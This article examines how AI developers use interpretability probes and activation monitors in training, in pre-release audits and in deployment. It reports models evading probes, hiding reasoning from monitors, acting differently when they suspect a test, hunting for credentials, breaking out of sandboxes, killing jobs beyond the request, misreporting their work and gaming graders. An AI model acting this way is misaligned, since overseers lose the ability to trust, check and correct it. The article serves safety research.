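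Gemini graded the final results with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels, so any systematic mistakes could appear in both the labels and the grades. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, but they report no independent judging by anyone outside Goodfire.

### When a model can learn to fool the probe

If training penalises a model whenever a deception probe responds, the model can improve its score either by deceiving less or by shifting its activations to where the probe doesn't respond. To produce that shift, training only has to add some $\delta$ to the activations for which $w\cdot\delta$ is negative. The model would then deceive as before, but the probe would no longer detect it. AI safety researchers call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique", and *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, asks whether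 Goodfire's approach really avoids the problem.

In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), researchers rewarded a language model for harmful answers that activation probes failed to flag. The model learned to evade some of the probes, even though training passed no gradients through them and so gave the model no direct information about how they worked.

That set-up rewarded harmful answers, so the model could earn a full reward only by beating the probe, whereas in Goodfire's set-up Gemma could earn one by correcting its mistakes properly. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* draws the general lesson that when an honest solution exists, a probe only has to be harder to fool than the honest solution is to learn. *Intentional design*, by Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath and his colleagues, has a similar central principle and warns against using interpretability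 to oppose what the model is learning from the data.

The other difference is that Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training wrote a correction, the frozen copy read it, and the probes scored the copy's activations. The trained model's own activations were not scored, so it could cheat only by writing text that misled the copy. This doesn't seem to have happened. As training went on, Gemini rated more of the corrections as sound, and the probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the copy's. The probe comparison used a single training run, and the researchers accept that longer training might make evasion worthwhile.

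A frozen probe may become outdated, but the same commenter worries more about retraining it periodically. A model trained against a new probe every 100 steps may end up with no easily readable representation of the property, whereas a team that trains against one frozen probe can probably still train another afterward.

In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire leaders McGrath and Dan Balsam agreed that these techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. But they argue that AI is advancing so quickly that every route to understanding and controlling it should be explored.

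Critics have another objection, which applies even if the model never fools the probe. One of them, replying to the same defence of research on model internals, wants to keep interpretability tools as a held-out test of whether a model is safe, since a test loses much of its value once a model has trained on it. Using probes as rewards is much easier to defend for hallucinations, where a team can look up the facts and would notice if the probe stopped working, than for concealed deception, where the probe may be the only evidence.

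### Keeping monitors out of the reward

Anthropic follows the critics' rule and doesn't train against its audits or its monitors of training and deployed models, which serve as the equivalent of a test set. When one of them reveals a problem, researchers build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare remedies. The training data for the remedy come from a third source. For Mythos Preview, for example, researchers designed the new training environments to look different from both the evaluations and the office work in which staff had seen the problem.

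The model still faces some pressure to evade the monitors, because people change the training in response to what the monitors find. If they keep changing it until the alarms stop, they may select a model that avoids setting off the alarms. But a few human decisions per run give the model far less opportunity to adapt than a reward on every attempt would.

The rule is also easy to break by accident. Anthropic applies it to chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because researchers read them for signs of bad intentions. A model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to leave those signs out. In about 8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the reward code access to the chain of thought. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science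 and engineering problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic doesn't know how much harm this did. In one test of whether a model can carry out a secret side task unnoticed, the success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0 per cent in earlier models to 3.8 per cent in Mythos Preview. The exposure may have contributed, but Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors.

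Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that a separate error had already exposed a small number of chains of thought in Opus 4.6. Redwood, which studies AI safety, thinks that inspecting the exact input to the reward code in 100 random episodes would probably have caught the larger error. That error affected 8 per cent of episodes, so the chance that a sample of 100 would contain no affected episodes is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The earlier error affected fewer than 1 episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of including an affected episode.

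For errors that rare, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes the chain of thought in a finished episode and reruns the reward code with everything else unchanged. If the reward moves by more than its normal random variation, the code is using the chain of thought when it shouldn't. Redwood guesses that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments would take a couple of person-weeks to set up. A team could protect an activation monitor similarly by replacing the probe's scores with random numbers and checking that no reward changes.

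## Examining a model before release

Anthropic keeps its monitors out of the training reward partly so that it can still trust them in the last checks before release. Most of those checks are behavioural. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one test in which the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and also finds information it could use to blackmail the engineer. If the model doesn't attempt blackmail, it may be unwilling to blackmail anyone, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. In the second case it might behave differently after release, but the transcripts can look the same in both.

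Testers can search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested, but a model may detect a test without writing that down. A white-box check looks for signs of this detection in the activations. Researchers can then steer the activations to suppress those signs and see whether the model behaves worse, which no purely behavioural test can do.

In February 2026, Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 covered, among other subjects, the model's awareness of being tested (Anthropic, 2026). Two months later, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview included about 30 pages on the model's internals, covering SAE features, vectors for emotions and personality traits, steering, and a tool that describes activations in words. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic again used SAEs to monitor training, citing the Mythos Preview card as precedent. For Opus 4.8, it again used the verbal descriptions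 and steered the model against test awareness. It also used the verbal descriptions in its investigation of security incidents that September, so they have become a regular tool.

OpenAI used similar methods in its analyses of emergent misalignment, but to study a failure in models it had fine-tuned to misbehave rather than to check a model about to be released.

### Turning activations into sentences

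An SAE returns a list of active features, which someone then has to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool that writes a description instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, and works as follows:

1. The original model, which stays frozen, reads a text. The software records its activations $h$ at one token, in a layer somewhat past the middle.
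2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives $h$ in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description $z$.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the activations.
4. Training reduces the squared distance $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

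Untrained, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received activations in that form. The researchers therefore begin by fine-tuning both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text up to each token. They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone bring the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and full training brings it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

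A high score doesn't prove that the description is true, because training rewards any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activations. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which "rabbit" meant a tax return. Starting training from summaries and penalising large changes in the verbaliser's writing keep the text readable, but neither tests whether it is true.

False details are the more common problem. When a text mentions a historical dynasty, the verbaliser may name a king the text doesn't mention. The activations for two kings of one dynasty are probably similar, so the wrong name may still help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions tend to get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens.

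Researchers can catch an invented king by reading the text, but they can't use the text to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. The NLA reported suspicion more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic, so the reports aren't just noise. But the verbaliser is itself a capable language model. It might recognise a contrived scenario from the activations and add the word "test" even if the original model had drawn no such conclusion, and the results would look much the same.

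Intervening on the activations gives stronger evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description indicated that the model already planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something the model used, at least for a simple poem.

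Compute limits how widely Anthropic can use the tool, because the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens per activation, describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens, so researchers choose a few positions.

### How often Mythos Preview suspected a test

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose to examine the colon that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming answer. The transcripts came from the company's automated behavioural audit, in which another model plays the user and simulates the environment. A language model first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. Another model then graded the NLA's descriptions for signs of suspicion, such as a reference to a simulated safety evaluation.

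Anthropic's main finding is that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts. In the detailed results, this figure counts conversations, and one audit can contain several that the model sees as separate. Of these conversations, 71.3 per cent showed no unspoken suspicion. Most complete audit transcripts contained some suspicion, though Anthropic thinks this is partly because some audits end with a debriefing that mentions evaluation more openly. The share of turns is much smaller. The last three rows of the table come from Anthropic's separate account of NLAs.

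| Material | Share with signs of suspicion | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, behavioural audit | About 29%, unspoken | Conversation |
| Mythos Preview, behavioural audit | 7.6%, spoken or unspoken (another 9.4% unclear) | Turn |
| Mythos Preview, staff coding sessions | About 0.3%, all unspoken | Turn |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16%, unspoken | Share of the test |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% | Problem |
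| Real claude.ai conversations | Under 1% | Share of the sample |

Anthropic considers 29 per cent low enough for the tests to give a reasonably comprehensive picture of the model. A rough calculation supports this, if suspicion is spread evenly. Suppose the model suspects a test in 29 per cent of conversations and always behaves perfectly in those, and testers see misbehaviour in 1 per cent of all conversations. All the misbehaviour then comes from the other 71 per cent, where the rate is 1.4 per cent, so the tests would have understated the problem, but not by much.

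The model was particularly likely to suspect a test when it faced being shut down, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation, or came across something unethical or dangerous during a routine task. If it suspected a test in 95 per cent of shutdown scenarios, an observed misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent could mean a rate of 20 per cent when it had no suspicion. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the alignment scores for these scenarios. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model that behaved well because it suspected a test could produce the same scores.

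The measurement is also in some doubt. Anthropic built a second detector from pairs of prompts, one presenting the situation as a test and the other not, and its results correlated only weakly with the NLA's. Anthropic describes four cases where the two agreed. In one, Mythos Preview played a shopping assistant for a darknet market and refused to buy weapons-grade uranium. It wrote about nuclear proliferation and never mentioned a test, while the NLA described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". The scenario is so far-fetched that the verbaliser could easily have inferred by itself that it was a test.

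Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said it suspected a test significantly more often than earlier models did. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, did so more than any other recent Claude, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). After the release of Opus 4.6, the blogger thezvi had predicted in *Claude Opus 4.6* that later models would get better at recognising tests but mention it less, and the second part looks wrong so far. Spoken suspicion is easier to count, but its rise doesn't mean that unspoken suspicion has become less common.

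### Suppressing the suspicion

Anthropic tested whether suspicion affected behaviour by steering an early version of Mythos Preview against it. The researchers built a direction for test awareness, much like a persona vector, from prompts in which an agent did or didn't recognise a test. They built two more from prompts about being monitored and about behaving differently when observed. They then repeated the behavioural audit while subtracting each direction from the activations at every layer, about as strongly as they could without making the output strange. As controls, they used directions built from meaningless pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

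When steering suppressed the model's test awareness, it mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Some, but not most, of its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

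This reading assumes that the steering removed test awareness and little else. A repeat of the experiment on Opus 4.8 casts doubt on that assumption, because one of the meaningless directions reduced spoken suspicion about as much as the real ones. A critic of the Opus 4.8 card argues that if the steering worked, some of the model's honesty depends on being observed, and if it didn't, Anthropic can't use the result as reassurance.

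The same critic objects that Claude models did much of the judging. Opus 4.7 summarised its successor's training transcripts and graded how well the successor followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. A variant of Opus 4.7 conducted some of the audits. The card acknowledges that Opus 4.7's biases could affect the grades, and Anthropic tested whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's. That test can't reveal blind spots the two models share. The UK AI Security Institute and the company Andon Labs ran their own tests, which answers part of the objection. But the objection also applies to NLAs, since both halves of an NLA are copies of the model being examined.

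### From a search for credentials to a steering test

White-box methods can also help explain past misbehaviour. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos Preview had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. It reported that it lacked the credentials to sign, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the memory of the program supervising it.

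Anthropic first looked at the SAE features. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model began inspecting the supervising program, and grew stronger as the model scanned the memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code peaked when the model suggested tools for copying a running program's memory. Features for persisting after failure and for trying a fallback method were also active. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to complete the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. The NLA's descriptions also pointed to risk, but neither tool gave clear evidence that the model represented its actions as wrong.

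The researchers then had the model continue the same session many times while they added or subtracted the risky-code feature. Both changes reduced the search for credentials. When they subtracted the feature, the model didn't consider inspecting the supervising program and carried on by ordinary means. When they added a moderate amount, it often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other cases, a small addition made misbehaviour more common and a larger one led to refusal.

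Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the forbidden action and a negative judgement of it. The emotion vectors closest to the feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", which fits this explanation, though the similarity was only 0.13, where 1 means the same direction. If the explanation is right, a release gate that blocked every model in which this feature was highly active might block the more cautious ones. Removing the feature could also remove part of what makes the model refuse.

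In one study, steering a model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. A developer who relied on the names of the vectors would probably have guessed the reverse.

Internal evidence can also help distinguish an accident from a deliberate act. In another session, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it, then widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests the broad search was an accident, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared.

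Failing to find a feature is weak evidence, however, because the SAE may not have one for the relevant concept. In a training task, the model deleted a test file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. The NLA's output suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens, but the researchers found no SAE feature for this reasoning. They suspect that the SAE was too small. The NLA could also have been wrong, and they didn't test whether the apparent reasoning affected the model's behavior.

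The tools were less useful for explaining why post-training had made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. The effect of a single feature often changed during training, so the researchers couldn't explain the misbehaviour by a rise or fall in the feature's activation. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases worked better and turned up examples that had reinforced the misbehaviour.

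### What the gate decides

Mythos Preview was capable enough that Anthropic wanted to check it before letting staff use it widely. For 24 hours, the company gave only a small group of testers access to the first usable version and kept it out of internal tools such as Claude Code, where the model can act on real systems. Staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams carried out about a dozen assessments in parallel. They ran a larger version of the behavioural audit and repeated it with test awareness suppressed. They also replayed a week of real prompts from staff, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation.

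The teams found no coherent misaligned goals, although they noticed that the model sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. They recommended going ahead, and the model became available internally on 24 February. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Early versions searched for credentials, and when a researcher asked one to end a single evaluation job, it shut down all of the researcher's colleagues' jobs.

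Anthropic gives several reasons for missing this. The automated auditor struggles to simulate very long working sessions, the small group of testers couldn't reproduce the variety of ordinary use, and the short deadline encouraged them to look for blatant failures. Some of the behaviour was also extremely rare. Monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, so 100,000 test transcripts would have less than a 10 per cent chance of containing one. Anthropic still thinks the check was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with practice runs and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

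The check was a real gate because staff had to wait for it, but Anthropic decided to proceed. It later restricted the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, largely because the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic doesn't attribute that restriction to anything it found in the activations. It also doesn't give a threshold above which the 29 per cent figure would have been too high, so it is hard to know what result would have stopped a release.

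An internal finding came closest to prompting a change during the audit of Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA indicated that the model kept representing the user's first language as something other than English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. The white-box check was useful because it identified something to repair, but it didn't block a release.

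### What the audits missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations of the kind the company regularly runs before release. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software.

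In July, Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. When researchers showed pieces of evidence from the incident one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79 per cent to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions.

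White-box tools should help to measure this kind of gap between a model's statements and its internal state, but here the results were inconclusive. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation in 234 of its actions, and in 44 of them the NLA indicated a real environment. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated in 2,430 answers, and the NLA showed stable signs of rationalisation in only 4 per cent of them. Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so even in these answers "building a justification for continuing" might just describe the text. The company regards the internal evidence as weak and places more trust in the chain of thought and the follow-up answers.

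The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say so but didn't significantly change its actions. When told unambiguously that a host was live on the public internet, it never uploaded the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90 per cent of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when placed three turns earlier. These results suggest what an instruction or safeguard would have to do, and the researchers got them without reading any activations.

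The pre-release audits found no misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested with a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within the permitted scope. White-box analysis of the audits would have had the same gap, because a tool can't find suspicious activations in a situation the model never encountered. Anthropic has since added such exercises to its standard tests, along with tasks the model can't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

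Finding the incidents was difficult too. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found the fourth incident in the missed set. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no further cases of similar severity.

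A model that suspects it is being tested may look safer than it would be in real use, which is the usual worry, but it may also look more dangerous. Mythos Preview behaved somewhat worse when researchers suppressed its suspicion of a test. But an unreleased research model involved in another incident behaved worse when it took its surroundings for a simulation. The researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped attacking, and it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the new runs. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time, and when they inserted one that the situation was simulated, it never stopped.

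The incidents led Anthropic to raise its official estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it changed the estimate from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures. It kept that rating for Opus 5.5 later in September. Anthropic released all three models, though it gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1.

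The newest results are better but hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Training may well have made the newer model more careful. But Anthropic says the model often suspects it is being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, and a task that can't be solved within the rules is fairly easy to recognise as a test. Repeating the scenarios with that suspicion suppressed, and with better controls than in the Opus 4.8 experiment, would help show how much of the improvement is real.

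## Monitoring a model in use

Once a model is in use, a team can no longer compare its output with answers prepared in advance. After a model scores a loan application, months pass before the bank knows whether the borrower defaults, and nobody checks most of what a chatbot writes. Monitoring therefore has to rely on what a team can measure immediately, including explanations and activations.

### Attribution drift

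Attribution drift occurs when different input variables come to contribute most to a model's predictions. A released model's weights stay fixed until someone retrains it, so the change usually comes from the data. If nearly all of this year's college applicants have the same test score, the score no longer separates them and its SHAP values shrink, though the model would treat any given applicant as before. An ordinary data monitor would also detect the shift in test scores, but it would raise the same alert for a variable the model ignores.

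Amazon SageMaker Clarify, part of Amazon's cloud platform for machine learning, reduces attribution drift to one number. It combines the SHAP values of many predictions into one attribution per variable, for the training data and again for the live data. It then compares the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure better known from testing search engines. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* defines it as

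$$\text{NDCG}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^m a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are the variables in order of their attribution in training, $f'_1,\dots,f'_m$ are the same variables in their live order, and $a(f)$ is always the training attribution. The logarithm divides the first place by 1, the second by about 1.58 and the third by 2, so changes near the top count for more. Clarify raises an alert when the score falls below 0.90.

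Suppose a credit model's training attributions are 0.6 for income, 0.3 for missed payments and 0.1 for age. The score's denominator is $0.6+0.189+0.05=0.839$. If income and missed payments swap places in the live data, the numerator is $0.3+0.379+0.05=0.729$ and the score is 0.87, which triggers an alert. If missed payments and age swap instead, the score is 0.97 and there is no alert. In AWS's example, reversing the order of three variables in a college admissions model gives a score of 0.69.

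The threshold can miss large changes because the formula uses the live attributions only to put the variables in order. Income could grow from 0.6 to 0.98 of the total and the score would still be a perfect 1. Suppose the bank's model also has a fourth variable, the applicant's postcode, that contributed nothing in training. If it became the second most important variable in live use, the score would be 0.94 and there would be no alert, though the bank would want to know. A team can catch such changes by also setting a limit on how far each variable's attribution may move.

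According to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*, the log entry for an alert doesn't identify a variable, because Clarify evaluates them all together. The sample message is also confusing, because it reports that drift of 0.76 "exceeds threshold 0.9" when the problem is that the score is too low. Staff have to open the full report to see which attributions changed. Amazon suggests that they then retrain the model, audit the systems that supply its data, or repair the data.

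Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Model Monitor, the service that runs these checks, on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but Amazon plans no new features. The calculation is simple enough that a team can run it without the service if it already stores SHAP values with each version of its model.

### Finding a short request in a long prompt

A language model has no short list of input variables to rank, so developers monitor it with probes. A probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already computes. It is hard to make a probe reliable across the enormous variety of text that users send.

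Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind approached this. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to pick out because they resemble questions that security staff and ordinary programmers ask for good reasons. The simplest probe they tried scores every token and takes the average:

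$$f(S)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w\cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the activations at token $j$, $n$ is the number of tokens and $w$ is the direction that the probe has learned. A prompt counts as harmful if $\sigma(f(S)+b)$ exceeds a threshold.

Averaging token scores works on short prompts but dilutes the signal in long ones. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores 4, each harmless token scores −1, and $b$ is 0. The request alone averages 4, which the sigmoid turns into 0.98. With 950 tokens of harmless code around it, the average is $(200-950)/1000=-0.75$, and the sigmoid gives 0.32. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, where 50 tokens have almost no effect on the average.

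The MultiMax probe replaces the average with a maximum:

$$f(S)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{j}\,(v_h\cdot y_j).$$

Here $y_j$ is the output of a small neural network applied to the activations, and each of the $H$ heads has its own direction $v_h$. Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token, so harmless text can't lower the score. But with a million harmless tokens, there are a million chances for one to score high by accident. One MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82 per cent of the long harmless prompts.

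DeepMind therefore selected a compromise for further tests. This probe takes a weighted average over each window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence. The table compares this probe with the other two designs and with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt.

| Classifier | Attacks missed in short prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
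|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The researchers trained all three probes on short prompts only. Training another design on long prompts gave similar overall accuracy but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. They also trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data, but this helped much less than choosing a better design.

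The paper claims at one point that a probe beats all the language models, but its main table gives that probe an overall error of 2.5 per cent, compared with 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Elsewhere it calls their performance "comparable", which is fairer and still a good result, since the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

### Paying for a second opinion only when it helps

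DeepMind got better results by combining the two. In a cascade, the probe decides the clear cases and a language model decides the rest:

$$f_{\text{cascade}}(S)=\begin{cases}\text{harmless}&\text{if the probe's score}\le\tau_1\\ \text{the language model's answer}&\text{if it lies between }\tau_1\text{ and }\tau_2\\ \text{harmful}&\text{if it is}\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, a prompt scoring 0.05 would pass, one scoring 0.95 would count as an attack, and one scoring 0.5 would go to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model and so uses more compute.

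The cascade missed fewer attacks than the language model alone while sending on fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Kramár and colleagues also report a lower test loss than Gemini 2.5 Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. These figures probably describe different thresholds. If every prompt cost the same to check, sending on 8 per cent would cost about a twelfth as much as checking everything, and a fiftieth would mean sending on only 2 per cent. Beyond a certain point, sending on more cases made the results worse, presumably because the language model's wrong answers replaced correct ones from the probe.

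The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain. The test loss also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which reflects DeepMind's priorities. A company more worried about attacks would choose different thresholds and might prefer a different probe.

The more serious limits concern what the monitor can detect. The probes examine only prompts, not Gemini's answers. They remain weaker on conversations whose harmful purpose emerges gradually, and people who disguise a request can still get past every classifier in the study. Kramár and colleagues suggest supplementing probes with measures of a user's overall activity. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on the public version of Gemini, but the figures come from test sets.

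Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar cascade, in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and send suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more compute. This cascade also uses linear probes. The main difference is that Anthropic's classifiers judge the model's answer together with the preceding conversation, which makes it harder to hide a harmful exchange by splitting it into pieces that each look innocent. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user.

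### Personal data at Rakuten, reward hacking on Baseten

Other companies can use probes without building them. In October 2025, Goodfire described a system for Rakuten, the Japanese e-commerce company, that detects personal data such as names and addresses. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with Goodfire's Myra Deng and Mark Bissell on the Latent Space podcast, covers the practical difficulties.

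The system has to mark individual tokens in both English and Japanese, since software can't hide a customer's name without knowing where the name begins and ends. Japanese is normally written without spaces, and a token may not end where a name does. Goodfire also couldn't train on real customer data, so it trained the probes on synthetic text and had to make them work on real messages. DeepMind had trouble with the same kind of shift, between the text a probe is trained on and the text it has to classify.

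A probe that marks individual tokens can make many mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, about 18 per cent of 200-token messages will contain at least one false alarm, since $1-0.999^{200}\approx0.18$. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only hides a word, but it would be unacceptable if every alarm blocked a customer or called a member of staff.

According to Latent Space, Goodfire argues for probes over a language model as judge mostly because probes are cheaper and faster, with no second large model to host. The Rakuten system uses SAE probes, which are classifiers trained on an SAE's features. Deng and Bissell also discuss why SAE probes sometimes do worse than probes on the raw activations, so a team should test both before it pays for an SAE.

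In October 2026, Goodfire launched a monitor for Kimi K3 on Baseten, a company that runs models for other businesses. Baseten's *How to build a day-0 API for Kimi K3* describes Kimi K3 as an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Baseten's customers have only black-box access to the model, but Baseten has the weights and can run the monitor's probe for them.

The monitor appears to build on Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), which reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. For instance, a coding agent might change a test so that faulty code passes. The user would see a passing test, so a warning based on the model's internal signal could be valuable.

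Press summaries of the launch give two sets of figures. In one, the monitor catches 94 per cent of bad sessions and raises false alarms on 8.7 per cent of good ones. In the other, it catches 93 per cent and raises false alarms on 5.5 per cent. The same probe could produce both sets at different thresholds, because a higher threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. The figures could also come from different test sets or different versions of the probe, and a customer should ask which explanation is correct before relying on either set.

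### How many alarms are real

Neither pair of figures tells a customer how many alarms will be real. That also depends on how common bad sessions are. If a share $p$ of sessions is bad, and the monitor catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}.$$

Suppose one session in 1,000 is bad. A million sessions then contain 1,000 bad ones and 999,000 good ones.

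| Monitor | Bad sessions caught | Bad sessions missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% caught, 8.7% false alarms | 940 | 60 | About 86,900 | 1.1% |
| 93% caught, 5.5% false alarms | 930 | 70 | About 54,900 | 1.7% |

With the first setting, a person would read about 93 flagged sessions for each bad one. The second setting misses ten more bad sessions but avoids 32,000 false alarms, and most teams would prefer it if people had to read every flagged session. The same probe would be far more useful in a training run where one session in ten contained a reward hack, because more than half the alarms would be real.

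A second stage has to remove nearly all of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. Suppose a language model reviews the 87,900 sessions that the first setting flags and correctly identifies 846 of the bad ones, or 90 per cent. For at least half of the remaining alarms to be real, it can let through at most 846 of the 86,900 false ones, just under 1 per cent. At that limit, staff would still receive about 1,700 alarms per million sessions, which would take 282 hours to review at ten minutes each.

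The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is harder to achieve than it sounds, because the only good sessions the reviewer gets are those the probe has already flagged. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic would therefore be a misleading guide. For example, the probe and the reviewer may both flag a coding session as cheating when the user asked the agent to rewrite the tests. A reviewer that reads the text and can check what the user asked for is more likely to correct the probe's mistakes than a second probe on the same activations.

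The reviewer also can't recover the 60 bad sessions that the probe passed. Together the two stages catch 84.6 per cent of bad sessions, less than either catches alone. The first stage of a cascade should therefore have a low threshold, even though this means more sessions to review.

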